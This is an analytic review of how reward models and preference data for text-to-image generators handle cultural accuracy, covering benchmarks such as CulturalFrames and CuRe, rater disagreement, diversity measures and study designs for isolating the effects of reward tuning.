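Reward tuning mostly depends on comparisons between pictures for the same prompt. *CulturalFrames* has pictures from several generators for most prompts, so a researcher could count how often a scorer gives the higher score to the picture raters prefer. The published correlations are evidence against using HPSv2 as a general measure of cultural accuracy, but weaker evidence that it would steer tuning in the wrong direction.

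### Preference training can improve agreement

UnifiedReward is good evidence that general preference data need not make a model worse at judging culture. Its training did not target cultural scenes, yet it raised agreement from 0.17 to 0.31 on prompt matching and from 0.01 to 0.17 on visual quality.

The original model's scores may understate its knowledge of the cultures. It had no specific training as a judge, so it might have detected that a dish was wrong but still given nearly every picture the same score. Preference training could then have taught it to grade pictures without adding to its knowledge of food. The similar gains on quality and prompt matching fit this explanation.

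HPSv2 was also trained on human preferences but agreed less with the raters than UnifiedReward did. The narrow preference data discussed earlier may be one reason, but the two scorers also differ in their networks, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Still, knowing that a scorer was trained on general preferences isn't enough to predict how well it will do.

When the researchers gave GPT-4o guidelines like those the human raters had used, VIEScore's correlation with the raters on prompt matching rose from 0.30 to 0.32, a small but statistically significant improvement.

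VIEScore's written reasons matched the raters' complaints less well. Four language models scored how fully those reasons covered the faults raters had found, and the average was 2.19 out of 5. The new instructions raised the average to 2.37. One picture was supposed to show a Japanese family eating *osechi-ryori*, the traditional New Year dishes. Raters objected that the food looked like sushi, the people held their chopsticks strangely and their faces were painted white. VIEScore's reasons listed the kimonos and sliding doors as strengths and described *osechi-ryori* as featuring prominently. If a reward consistently made the same mistake, tuning could add more kimonos without correcting the food.

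### Why cultural raters and preference scores may diverge

In the *CulturalFrames* ratings, the overall score correlated more strongly with how well the image matched the prompt (0.68) than with visual quality (0.45). *CulturalFrames* contrasts this with side-by-side preference data, in which quality often dominates. If preference data gives quality more weight than cultural raters do, a reward model can fit its training data well and still misrank the images those raters scored.

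The survey's wording may explain part of the 0.68. For the overall score, raters answered "how well do you think the image reflects the prompt?", which nearly repeats the question about matching the prompt. Asking "Which picture would you rather use?" might have produced a different balance. The evidence that preference data favours quality is also uneven. The written rules for HPDv2 and ImageRewardDB put quality first, but Pick-a-Pic users simply chose the picture they preferred.

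Visual quality and cultural accuracy also overlap. When *CulturalFrames* raters gave a picture a low quality score, they said it looked unnatural about half the time. The researchers found that this often meant a scene or object was implausible for the culture. This may help explain why scores from DeQA, a model trained to judge image quality, barely correlated with the raters' quality scores.

Pairwise comparison can favour quality even if the raters care more about culture. As described earlier, when FLUX made a cultural mistake, it usually repeated it in at least three of four pictures. Both pictures show the mistake in three of the six possible pairs if three pictures have it, and in all six if all four do. In those pairs, raters can choose only by the light, the faces or other details, so their choices cannot show that they wanted a different dish.

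If raters score each picture separately, they can record that both pictures in a pair are wrong. A reward model trained on these scores could learn to give pancakes a low score even when the generator produces no better picture for comparison. It would still need some pictures of soup to learn that soup is right.

### Stereotypes and the overall score

In *CulturalFrames*, the correlation between a stereotype flag and the overall score was only −0.21. A reward model trained on overall scores might therefore do little to discourage stereotypes.

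The correlation is small partly because flags are rare. For a yes-or-no flag, the average drop in the overall score, in standard deviations, is

drop = |correlation| / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of ratings with a flag. If p is between 0.10 and 0.16, the drop is about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. This assumes that the reported correlation behaves like an ordinary one, but it suggests that raters did give flagged pictures noticeably lower scores on average.

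It's unclear how much of this drop the stereotypes caused, because raters could have marked down the same pictures for other faults, such as the wrong food or distorted hands. A well-drawn picture of a Vietnamese family wearing conical hats while eating the right soup is harder for a reward model to judge. It matches every word of the prompt, and the hats make the country easier to recognise. A reward model trained on overall scores might rate it highly, while one trained on a separate question about stereotypes would be more likely to penalise it.

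Asking a separate question would not identify every stereotype either. Raters judged single pictures, so the 10% to 16% figure probably leaves out some stereotypes that appear only across a set.

A generator's popularity doesn't predict how raters will score its images for stereotypes. Raters in *CuRe* used a scale from 1 to 5. For items from richer countries, the average stereotype score rose from 1.65 with Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 1.86 with FLUX.1-dev, which ranks far higher on public preference leaderboards. For items from developing countries, it fell from 2.02 to 1.82. These generators differ in much more than preference tuning, so the results don't show what tuning does to stereotypes.

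### Whether disagreement is noise

Cultural raters disagree a lot with each other. The usual measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement coefficient is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *CulturalFrames* it was 0.32 for matching the prompt, 0.28 for visual quality and 0.36 for the overall score. Other cultural benchmarks have similar or lower agreement, so the low values are not specific to this survey.

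Raters agreed least on visual quality, where differences between regions and communities should matter least, which suggests that much of their disagreement has little to do with culture. Some of it comes from how people use the scale. In their explanations, two Chinese raters both objected that a picture didn't show the porridge eaten at the Laba Festival, but one scored the match 0 and the other 0.5.

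Ambiguous questions and misread scales also add noise to the ratings. *CuRe* showed raters a picture of mountains and fjords generated from the word "Hardangerbunad", a traditional Norwegian costume. When the survey asked how likely the item was to be found in Norway, one rater gave it 1 because it showed no costume. Another also noted that it wasn't a costume but gave it 5 because the landscape was typically Norwegian. Both answers are reasonable, depending on what "the item" means. Another rater appears to have read the scale backwards, calling a picture of cowboy hats "pretty accurate" and giving it 1.

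Other disagreements are about the culture itself. One rater complained that the Sikh children in a *CulturalFrames* picture looked foreign, and another objected that Sikh girls don't wear turbans, though some do. The second rater may have been describing their own family's custom, or may not have been Sikh, since the study recruited raters by country. Averaging the scores would hide whether the picture or the rater was wrong.

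Age may matter too. Raters aged 45 or over gave an average of 0.68 for matching the prompt, compared with 0.75 for those aged 18 to 24. In Chile, the averages were 0.45 and 0.77 respectively. The researchers consider the overall gap meaningful because splitting the ratings at random produced differences of only 0.01. But a random split puts some of each person's ratings in every group, which evens out differences between strict and lenient raters. A fairer test would keep each rater's scores together when assigning groups at random. This problem matters especially for Chile, which had only 35 raters with an average age of 31, so the oldest group may have been very small.

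Asking raters to judge some pictures twice would help separate noise from real disagreement. If a rater from Huế always accepts clam rice for breakfast and a rater from Hanoi always rejects it, averaging their scores would hide a real disagreement. If each of them gives a different answer a week later, collecting more ratings per picture would help average out the noise.

### Similarity to photographs

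Bayramli and colleagues tested whether three standard measures could predict raters' scores for how closely a generated picture resembled real photographs. The rank correlations with those scores were 0.05 for SSIM, −0.11 for FID and −0.14 for LPIPS. FID and LPIPS measure distance, so negative correlations are expected, but all three correlations are very weak. FID was also poorly suited to the task because it normally compares large sets of pictures.

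The researchers then trained their own measure, CultDiff-S, on the human scores. It reached 0.18, the best of the four but still far too low to replace raters. It was trained with the loss

loss = average of w · [y·d² + (1 − y)·max(0, m − d)²]

Here d is the distance between the network's representations of two pictures. The label y is 1 if the pictures should be close and 0 if they should be at least m apart. Generated pictures with an average human score of 3 or more counted as close to the photographs, and the rest as far from them.

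A possible weakness is the weight w, which is the human score rescaled to between 0 and 1. A picture of the wrong dish scored 1 out of 5 gets the lowest weight, possibly zero, so the network learns least from the clearest failures. Giving those pictures more weight might improve the measure, although the low agreement between raters would still limit it.

*CuRe* also reports that common automatic scores correlate poorly with its raters' judgements, and adds that a scorer may rate a generator too highly if both were trained on the same pictures. It proposes instead comparing pictures made from an item's name alone with pictures made from its category, such as "dumpling". Pictures for "pierogi" had a similarity of 0.83 to pictures of dumplings, while those for the Ghanaian dish banku reached only 0.49. The paper reports that such measures agree more closely with human judgements than the common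 scores do.

Tuning a generator to raise this similarity score would be risky, because it could do so by drawing a generic dumpling for every kind of dumpling. When the prompt included banku's category and country, FLUX.1-dev and two other generators produced pictures that a Ghanaian rater might still reject as generic dumplings.

On a public preference leaderboard, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had 441 more points than Stable Diffusion 1.5, which implies that it would win about 93% of comparisons between the two. But when raters judged whether the pictures looked typical of their country, the average scores were almost the same, at 2.99 out of 5 for 3.5 Large and 2.72 for 1.5. The comparison is indirect because leaderboard prompts are usually more detailed than the bare names used here, but it shows that a large gain in general preference can come with only a small gain in cultural accuracy.

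### When the score stays level and the ratings fall

*Exposing Blindspots* tested image editors by having them apply the same instruction to a picture five times, each time editing the previous result. The instruction named a subject and a country, such as a traditional wedding in Korea. People from that country then compared the original picture with the first, third and fifth edits.

Between the original and the fifth edit, CLIPScore rose by 0.7% on average, while the human score fell by more than 40%. This shows why a stable text-matching score can't rule out damage from tuning. It is not an example of reward overoptimisation, though, because no reward guided the edits.

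The human score is the average of visual quality and cultural representation, so the loss of cultural accuracy that the researchers infer explains only part of its decline. The human score had a correlation of 0.78 with an automatic aesthetic score, which doesn't measure cultural accuracy, and 0.42 with CLIPScore. Much of the decline may therefore reflect pictures that had become distorted or ugly after several edits.

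The study also has its own culture-aware measure. Software retrieves Wikipedia text about the subject, a language model turns it into yes-or-no questions, and a vision-language model answers them from the picture. The researchers report that this measure agreed with people on the best picture 73.8% of the time and on the worst 83.7%.

The detailed results in the appendix are less encouraging, though agreement may be defined differently there than in the headline figures. Across all editors and countries, agreement averages about 48% for choosing the original as best and 67% for choosing the fifth edit as worst. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, whose human scores fell by only about 3%, the averages are 35% for best and 41% for worst. Picking one of four pictures at random would give 25%. The measure seems to work best when editing has badly damaged the picture, and much less well when the differences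 are subtle.

### Asking people what a picture means

A better scorer would still need someone to decide what it should measure. Qadri, Diaz and colleagues argue in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI* (2025) that researchers should decide this with the people depicted. They held workshops with 37 participants in three South Asian countries to study how people interpret and judge generated pictures of their own cultures. They call an evaluation "thick" if it is detailed, tied to a particular setting, built through discussion and based on the community's own idea of good representation.

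A developer can't tell from a score of 0.5 whether the porridge had the wrong ingredients or the family looked foreign. Written comments like those in *CulturalFrames* can make this clear, but the raters are still answering questions chosen by the researchers. In a discussion, participants can object to the questions. People from Hanoi might say that the food in a breakfast picture is correct, but that a family sitting around a large dining table on a school morning looks foreign, a detail nobody would have listed as a cultural item to check.

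Discussions also suit sets of pictures, because participants can point out patterns that a rater who sees one picture at a time cannot report. For example, they could look at 20 pictures of breakfast from one generator and notice that all the families are rich, or that the grandmother is always cooking.

A workshop with 37 people can't supply the hundreds of thousands of comparisons in datasets such as HPDv2, and confident speakers can steer a group's opinion. The results also depend on who takes part, as they do in a survey. Qadri and colleagues offer a way to find the right questions, such as those about the table and the grandmother. Researchers could then survey more raters individually and train a reward model on the answers.

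## Designing a comparison that isolates the effect of reward tuning

Suppose a reward-tuned generator averages 3.8 out of 5 for prompts about breakfast in American towns and 2.8 for prompts about breakfast in Vietnamese ones. This gap of 1.0 matters to people who use the generator in Vietnam, but it doesn't show that the reward caused it, because the base model may already have had a gap:

gap after tuning = gap before tuning + change in the gap

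Tuning narrowed the gap slightly if the base model averaged 3.6 and 2.5 (a gap of 1.1), but more than doubled it if the base model averaged 3.5 and 3.1 (a gap of 0.4). A benchmark that tests only the finished generator gives the same result in both cases.

Researchers need to compare the same generator before and after tuning. If the base model is unavailable, another company's untuned generator can't replace it, because that generator would also differ from the tuned one in its training pictures, captions and text encoder.

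### One base model at several checkpoints

The simplest approach is to tune an open base model. The researchers then know the reward and the tuning prompts, and they can save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during tuning. They should test every checkpoint with the same prompt text and number of denoising steps, and with prompt revision switched off.

The base and tuned models should also start from the same noise. Holtermann and colleagues used one fixed random seed for every prompt, so their pictures in different languages all began from the same noise. A tuning study could use the same list of 50 seeds at each checkpoint. Each tuned picture could then be compared with the base picture from the same seed, which removes some of the random variation from the comparison.

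The result can depend heavily on which training checkpoints the researchers test. Hong and colleagues tuned the generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps, but with HPS as the reward, their measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. A study that tested only the checkpoint at step 3,000 would be testing a broken generator that no developer would release. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that reward hacking can also appear very early in training, so the first checkpoints should be close together, for example at steps 50, 100, 200 and 400.

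When researchers test many checkpoints, one is likely to look bad by chance. They should therefore choose the checkpoint for the main comparison before they see any ratings for cultural prompts. A sensible choice is the one a developer would release, such as the checkpoint with the best human ratings on familiar prompts.

Further training can change a generator whatever the reward. To measure this effect, the researchers can tune a second copy of the base model with the reward scores shuffled at random among the pictures for each prompt. For Diffusion-DPO, they can swap the preferred and rejected pictures in a random half of the pairs. This control copy sees the same prompts but learns nothing about preferences. If its pictures of Vietnam get worse by the same amount as the reward-tuned copy's, the content of the reward did not cause the decline. The researchers can also repeat both kinds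 of tuning from several seeds, because a single run may be unusual.

### Prompts of equal difficulty

Researchers need to pair each cultural prompt with a familiar one of similar length and content, such as "a family having breakfast in Vietnam" with "a family having breakfast in Ohio". They also have to check that the Ohio prompt is close to the reward model's training prompts, since otherwise it doesn't count as familiar.

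The two prompts should also get similar ratings with the base model. On a five-point scale, a prompt that starts at 4.7 can gain at most 0.3, while one that starts at 3.0 can gain up to 2.0. Without matching, the cultural prompts could show larger gains just because they had more room to improve.

Matching prompts by rating can bias the comparison. If cultural prompts usually score lower, those that match the familiar prompts will include some that scored well by luck, and their ratings will tend to fall the next time even if nobody has tuned the generator. Researchers can avoid this by using one batch of base pictures to match the prompts and a new batch for the comparison.

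Matching also removes cultural prompts whose subjects the base model can't draw at all. This is appropriate for measuring the effect of tuning, since tuning can't have caused the failure if the base model already couldn't draw a dish. But the result then applies only to the remaining prompts, and the researchers should report the removed ones separately.

### The difference in differences

The main quantity is how much more, or less, the cultural prompts gained from tuning than the familiar ones:

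difference in differences = (tuned − base on cultural prompts) − (tuned − base on familiar prompts)

The researchers subtract the base model's score from the tuned model's score, once using reward scores and once using human ratings. The subtraction makes reward scores safer to compare across prompts because it cancels any constant added to all the scores for one prompt.

All numbers in this example are invented. People who know the place in the prompt gave the ratings.

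| Measure | Prompts | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Familiar | 1.0 | 1.8 | +0.8 |
| Reward | Cultural | 0.6 | 1.3 | +0.7 |
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | Familiar | 3.6 | 3.9 | +0.3 |
| Human rating, 1 to 5 | Cultural | 3.5 | 3.1 | −0.4 |

The difference in differences is −0.1 for the reward and −0.7 for the human ratings. On the cultural prompts, tuning raised the reward model's scores, but the Vietnamese raters liked the tuned pictures less. This is reward overoptimisation, and it occurred at a checkpoint where pictures for the familiar prompts were still improving. A developer who watched only the reward would conclude that tuning had worked almost equally well on both sets.

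The calculation assumes that both sets would have gained equally if the reward had scored both with equal accuracy. The control copy partly tests this assumption. If its difference in differences is also far from zero, the two sets respond differently to any further training, and the matching has failed.

Other patterns need different explanations:

- If ratings rise by 0.3 on both sets, tuning didn't widen the gap, and whatever gap remains was there in the base model. This doesn't show that the reward model recognises a Vietnamese breakfast. Raters may have given higher scores to sharper pictures of the same wrong pancakes, so they need a separate question about the food.
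- If ratings fall by 0.5 on both sets, the difference in differences is again zero, although tuning made everything worse. Researchers should therefore always report the two changes as well as the difference between them.
- If the reward rises only on familiar prompts and ratings of the cultural ones fall, the loss is probably a side effect of changing the weights. The reward model did not favour the worse pictures.
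- If ratings rise more on cultural prompts, tuning may have fixed a general fault that was more common there, such as ignoring part of the prompt.

An average can also hide opposite changes. Pictures of weddings might improve while pictures of breakfasts get worse, so the researchers should look at the change for each pair of prompts.

### Adding a second language

The same design can test whether tuning affects prompts in another language. It needs four versions of each prompt:

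- "a family having breakfast"
- "a family having breakfast in Vietnam"
- "Một gia đình đang ăn sáng"
- "Một gia đình đang ăn sáng ở Việt Nam"

The third and fourth prompts are translations of the first and second. For each pair, the effect of language is

(tuned − base in Vietnamese) − (tuned − base in English)

Suppose that tuning cuts the share of pictures with a believable Vietnamese breakfast from 40% to 10% for the third prompt, which is in Vietnamese but doesn't name the country, and hardly changes it for the others. The tuned generator can still draw the breakfast and follow Vietnamese text, but it no longer uses the prompt's language as a cue to the place. If results get worse for both Vietnamese prompts, the generator has probably become worse at following Vietnamese text. If they get worse for the second and fourth prompts, it has become less likely to draw Vietnamese breakfasts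 even when the prompt names the country.

Adding French versions would help show whether a loss is specific to Vietnamese or affects any language other than English. To keep the reward scores comparable, the reward model should receive the same English text for a prompt and its translation.

*Where Culture Fades* (2025) similarly compares prompts that contain only a noun with prompts that add a cultural description, across 15 language and region groups. Two vision-language models assign each picture to one of the groups or mark it "unrecognisable". Their labels can show whether a generator followed the description, but only raters who know Vietnam can judge whether the breakfast is believable.

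### What one picture per prompt can't show

If researchers make one picture for each of 100 prompts about Vietnam and 60 of the pictures contain a conical hat, they can't tell whether 60 of the prompts always produce a hat and the other 40 never do, or whether every prompt produces one 60% of the time. *CulturalFrames* lists its use of one picture per prompt as a limitation for this reason.

More pictures also make it possible to measure a change for a single prompt. If tuning raises the share of pictures with hats from 30% to 60%, the standard error of the difference is about 34 percentage points with four pictures from each model and about 9 points with 50. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) used samples of this size, with 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts, to estimate how reward scores are distributed.

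Homogenisation within a culture is a property of a set, so a single picture contains no information about it. A common measure is the Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from the way ecologists count species. The calculation starts with a table K that gives the similarity of every pair among n pictures, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. If λ1 to λn are the eigenvalues of K/n, which add up to 1, then

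Vendi score = exp(−sum of λ · log λ)

The score is 1 if the pictures are identical and n if they are all completely different. If two pictures count as identical when they show the same dish and as completely different otherwise, the eigenvalues are the shares of each dish. A set that is half noodle soup and half pancakes scores 2, and a set that is 90% pancakes and 10% soup scores 1.38.

What a diversity score measures depends on how similarity is defined. *Beyond Aesthetics* generated eight pictures at a time from prompts that named no country, matched each picture to a known item, and averaged the results over 50 repetitions. For food pictures from Imagen 2, the published figures imply about 7.3 different dishes but only 4.7 different countries in each set of eight. A similarity measure based on the whole picture would also count differences in lighting and camera angle. To test whether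 tuning removes a dish such as soup from the output, researchers should compare which dishes appear.

Rare dishes have little influence on the ordinary score. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends it to a family of scores of order q:

Vendi score of order q = exp(log(sum of λ^q) / (1 − q))

A smaller q gives more weight to rare items. With 90% pancakes and 10% soup, the score is 1.90 at q = 0.1, compared with 1.38 for the standard version, where q approaches 1. The paper recommends values between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring variety. But small values also magnify labeling errors. If all 50 pictures show pancakes and someone labels one as soup, the score at q = 0.1 rises from 1 to 1.77.

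The Vendi score can also measure homogenisation between cultures. Suppose the sets of pictures of breakfast in Vietnam, Peru and France each score 4. The combined set scores 12 if the three sets have nothing in common, and 4 if they all contain the same mixture. Dividing the combined score by the average score per country gives 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so a fall in this ratio after tuning means the pictures of different countries have become more alike. A rise isn't necessarily good, since stereotypes can also cause it.

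Pictures can be varied without being accurate. Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality, and *CuRe* found that measures of cultural variety tended to run opposite to human judgements. If a base model sometimes draws a landscape when asked for breakfast, tuning that fixes the mistake will lower its score. Raters can mark which pictures are believable, and the researchers can then calculate the score using the same number of believable pictures from each model.

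### Asking the raters

In a blind pairwise test, a rater sees one picture from the base model and one from the tuned model for the same prompt, in random order, and chooses one without knowing which is which. These choices directly measure the effect of tuning. If raters choose the tuned model's picture in 60% of pairs for familiar prompts and 40% of pairs for culturally specific prompts, the difference in differences is −20 percentage points.

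A pairwise test also checks the reward directly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gain of 0.7 in the score predicts that people will choose the tuned picture about 67% of the time, provided the scores are on the same scale as in training. If Vietnamese raters choose it only 40% of the time, the reward's prediction is wrong.

In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), Otani, Togashi and colleagues point out that comparing pictures is easier for raters than scoring each one separately, and tends to give more consistent answers. But a picture can win a comparison because the other one is bad. Otani and colleagues prefer separate scores, which remain meaningful when the generators change. A tuning study can use both by asking raters which picture is better and then whether each one is believable.

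Specific wording can make raters agree more. When Otani and colleagues replaced generic answer labels with specific ones, agreement measured by Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.07 to 0.26 on how well a picture matched its prompt, and from 0.18 to 0.39 on realism. For the Vietnamese pictures, "Would a family in Vietnam eat this for breakfast?" should work better than "How good is the cultural accuracy?"

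For some questions, raters should compare sets of pictures. A rater could see 16 base pictures and 16 tuned ones for the same prompt and say which set is more repetitive and which relies more on clichés. Blinding is imperfect here because tuned pictures often share a style. In the study by Hong and colleagues, tuning on HPS produced over-saturated colours. Raters may notice this, so they shouldn't know that the study is about tuning.

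Raters from Vietnam and the United States should judge both sets of pictures. If the Vietnamese raters prefer the base pictures of Vietnam and the Americans prefer the tuned ones, the tuned pictures probably contain mistakes that only people who know the country notice. If both groups prefer the base pictures, the tuned ones more likely have a general fault, such as distorted faces.

The two groups must be comparable in other ways. Otani and colleagues found that one group of annotators gave Stable Diffusion's pictures an average of 3.81 for realism, while a group that also had to be in an English-speaking country gave 2.83. If annotators in Hanoi and Chicago were screened differently, the effect of the screening could therefore be mistaken for a cultural difference. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) found that demographic groups differ in the harms they see in generated pictures, but did not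 record the demographics of the raters who applied the official safety policy. A study of tuning should collect the same demographic information from every rater.

It also helps if each rater judges both base and tuned pictures, as in pairwise tests. In *CulturalFrames*, Chilean women gave pictures an average score of 0.80 for matching the prompt, while Chilean men gave 0.68. If mostly women rated the base pictures and mostly men rated the tuned ones, tuning could appear to lower scores even if it had no effect.

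### A model for prompts and raters

A thousand answers from ten people about ten prompts contain much less information than a thousand answers from different people about different prompts. One rater may like saturated colours, and one prompt may happen to suit the tuned generator. A mixed model allows for both by estimating how much prompts and raters vary. For pairwise choices, it can take the form

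log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b · cultural + prompt effect + rater effect

Here p is the probability of choosing the tuned picture, and "cultural" is 1 for cultural prompts and 0 for familiar ones. The coefficient b is the difference in differences, in log odds. The prompt and rater effects are random effects, so the model treats the prompts and raters in the study as samples from larger populations. Adding a term for whether the rater knows the place would separate the effect of that knowledge from the effect of the prompt set.

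Ignoring how individual raters behave can make a result look more certain than it is. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that p-values rose when the analysis accounted for each rater's behavior across items. The best number of raters also increased, from 40 to 100 for one dataset and from 9 to 20 for another.

### How many prompts and raters

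Many studies of image generators use three raters per picture. *ImagenHub* (2023) chose that number after a pilot in which ten people rated 15 pictures from one generator and the average score hardly changed with the number of raters included. The pilot supports using three raters to estimate an average, but it doesn't show that three are enough to detect a difference between two versions of a generator.

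A rough calculation can give a starting point. Suppose separate groups of Vietnamese and American raters judge the cultural and familiar pairs. The standard error of the difference between their choices is about

SE = √(2(s² + 0.25/m)/n + 2t²/R)

Each set has n prompts, each prompt gets m answers, and each country has R raters. The standard deviation between prompts in how often people choose the tuned picture is s, and the standard deviation between raters is t. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% level if the difference is at least 2.8 times the standard error.

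Suppose the researchers want to detect a difference of 10 percentage points and guess that s is 0.15 and t is 0.10. They plan to collect ten answers per prompt, each about a different pair of pictures.

| Raters in each country | Prompts needed in each set |
|---|---|
| 10 | No number is enough |
| 20 | 345 |
| 40 | 123 |
| 80 | 93 |

With ten raters, the variation between raters alone makes the standard error too large, however many prompts the study includes. With 40 raters and 123 prompts, each rater gives about 31 answers, which is a short survey. Detecting a smaller effect takes much more data, because a difference half as large requires half the standard error.

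The values of s and t should come from a pilot. Researchers can then simulate the whole study many times, fit the mixed model to each simulation, and count how often it detects the effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) did this for human ratings of generated text and concluded that many published evaluations were too small, particularly in the number of raters per item. Otani and colleagues found that a stable ranking of image generators needed more than 500 pictures from each. A comparison of matched pairs may need fewer, but researchers would need a pilot to find out how many.

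Published reports often leave out the details needed for such planning. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on image generation, 20 of which included human evaluations. Only four of those 20 gave the number of ratings per picture, and none reported how well the raters agreed. Publishing each answer with an anonymous rater ID and a prompt ID would let others estimate s and t for their own studies.

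### Outcome measures related to the reward

If researchers tune a generator on HPS and then test it with HPS, a higher score shows only that the optimization worked. Testing with a related scorer can have nearly the same problem. PickScore, like HPS, was built from CLIP, and other reward models reuse the HPDv2 preference data, so any of them may share HPS's mistakes. When Hong and colleagues tuned on HPS, a CLIP-based aesthetic score also rose, while measures of whether the pictures contained the right objects fell. Otani and colleagues warn that training a generator to match CLIP can inflate its CLIPScore.

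A diversity score can depend on the reward used for tuning in ways that are hard to spot. *Beyond Aesthetics* multiplies the Vendi score by an average quality score from HPSv2. Suppose tuning on HPSv2 raises that quality score from 0.25 to 0.30, while the Vendi score, divided by the number of pictures, falls from 0.60 to 0.51. The product rises from 0.150 to 0.153, so the generator appears slightly more diverse although it lost 15% of its variety. The network that measures similarity should also be checked for a connection to the reward. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024), which adapts the measure to account for the prompt, compares pictures with DINOv2, a network trained without captions or preference data.

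Using an unrelated scorer reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had visible distortions. HPS gave the undistorted picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, and DeQA, a separately trained model of image quality, did so in 51%, both close to chance. Two scorers can therefore both fail to detect harm from tuning, so the main outcome should be the judgement of people who know the culture.

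## Reward models and preference data built with cultural knowledge

If reward models score pancakes above noodle soup because their raters didn't know Vietnamese breakfasts, developers could train new ones on the judgements of people who do. *CARE* (2025) applies this approach to language models, combining 3,490 questions about particular cultures with about 31,700 answers judged by natives of those cultures. A modest amount of this data improved the models' cultural awareness more than a larger set of generic preferences did. Models that already did well on cultural questions gained the most. If the same holds for images, a generator that sometimes draws noodle soup when asked for a Vietnamese breakfast will benefit more than one that never does.

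### A reward model trained on cultural raters' scores

Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, trained an image reward model on the *CulturalFrames* ratings. Each example is a prompt with two generated pictures, one of which the cultural raters scored higher. They used 3,323 pairs, 70% of them for training, and trained the model with the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier. They started from Phi-3.5-vision, a 4.2-billion-parameter vision-language model, and made two additions.

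One is a fixed instruction placed before every prompt. It tells the model to check the picture against the prompt and its implicit cultural context, including family life, greetings, dining, religion and festivals, and to penalize out-of-place elements and generic stereotypes. The instruction is the same for every country, so it supplies no facts about any of them. Phi must get those facts from its original training or from the roughly 2,300 training pairs, which cover ten countries but not Vietnam.

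The other addition is a new reward head, the part of the network that outputs the score. Usually this is one linear layer applied to the network's final state. Chang and Chen argue that small details, such as utensils and gestures, may fade before that point. Their head, SkipCA, returns to the representations of small patches of the picture from before the language model processed them. If h is the final state and v(j) represents patch j, then

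weight(j) = softmax over patches of (h·W_Q)·(v(j)·W_K) / √d

reward = L(sum over patches of weight(j) · v(j)·W_V)

The three W matrices and the linear layer L are learned, and d is the length of the vectors being compared. Since L is linear, the reward is also (apart from a constant)

reward = sum over patches of weight(j) · s(j), where s(j) = L(v(j)·W_V)

The patch scores s(j) depend only on the picture, so the prompt affects the reward only through the weights. Suppose a patch of noodle soup scores 0.8 and a patch of bare table scores 0.1. If the prompt asks for a breakfast in Vietnam, weights of 0.9 on the soup and 0.1 on the table give a reward of 0.73. If it asks for a breakfast in Ohio, the soup still scores 0.8, so the model can lower the reward only by moving weight to the table. Weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.24.

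### How much the accuracy figure shows

The latest version of the paper reports that the model gave the higher score to the raters' preferred picture in 83.49% of test pairs.

| Scorer | Accuracy | Trained on these pairs? | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and Chen | 83.49% | Yes | 0.21 |
| VQAScore | 76.83% | No | 2.82 |
| GPT-4o | 72.54% | No | 0.42, through an online service |
| PickScore | 67.96% | No | 0.06 |
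| CLIPScore | 52.60% | No | 0.01 |

Speed matters because reward tuning can require scoring very many pictures. At these rates, scoring 100,000 pictures would take the new model about 6 hours and VQAScore about 78 hours.

PickScore's 68% is well above chance on a test that, like reward tuning, compares pictures for the same prompt. It is also slightly above the 57% to 66% that Su and colleagues found for four common reward models on a standard test set. A general preference score may therefore favor the right picture for most cultural prompts. But these pairs are probably easier to judge, because they often match a strong generator against a weak one and exclude close calls.

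Chang and Chen removed about 9% of pairs because the human scores were too similar, but this raised their new model's measured accuracy only a little. If the model had only guessed on those pairs, its accuracy over all pairs would still be about 80%.

Training gives the new model a larger advantage because, unlike the other scorers, it learned from the same raters, generators and kinds of prompt that appear in the test. Researchers could test whether the new design helps by using the same pairs to train PickScore and a copy of Phi with an ordinary linear head.

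When the researchers removed the cultural instruction at test time, accuracy fell to 74.68%, below that of VQAScore. But the model had always been trained with the instruction, so any change to the input format might have lowered accuracy, whatever the instruction said. A better test would train one model without the instruction and another with an equally long instruction that doesn't mention culture.

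The paper also doesn't state whether the researchers kept all pairs for a prompt in the same split. Each prompt has about 3.4 pairs on average. If they assigned pairs at random, a test pair from a prompt with three pairs would have at least one of the other two in the training set 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²). Pairs can also share pictures. If the training set shows that picture A beats B and B beats C, the model can rank A above C in the test without having learned anything about the culture.

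Even if the training and test sets shared no prompts, a reward model could do fairly well by recognising each generator's style, because raters tended to score GPT-Image's pictures higher than FLUX's. Testing on a generator and a country that are both absent from the training set would rule this out.

The size of the test set is unclear too. 15% of 3,323 pairs is about 498, but the model's two accuracies, 83.49% and 74.68%, correspond to 455 and 407 correct pairs out of 545. None of the other scorers' figures matches a whole number out of 545, so they may come from a different set of pairs. Another version of the paper gives the new model 82.12% in its abstract and 80.54% in its results, but its figures for the other scorers are the same. With about 500 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of just under 2 percentage points. The 6.7-point lead over VQAScore is therefore probably not due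 to chance, provided that both were tested on the same pairs.

Even if the 83% accuracy were reliable, it would not show that the model detects implicit expectations, because the images in many pairs differ in how well they meet explicit ones. In one example from the paper, the prompt asks for a priest blessing herbs in a German country church. The model gave 0.54 to the preferred picture and 0.05 to the other, which a rater had rejected because it showed no church. Detecting a missing church requires no knowledge of German customs. Reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which raters objected only to implicit details would be more informative.

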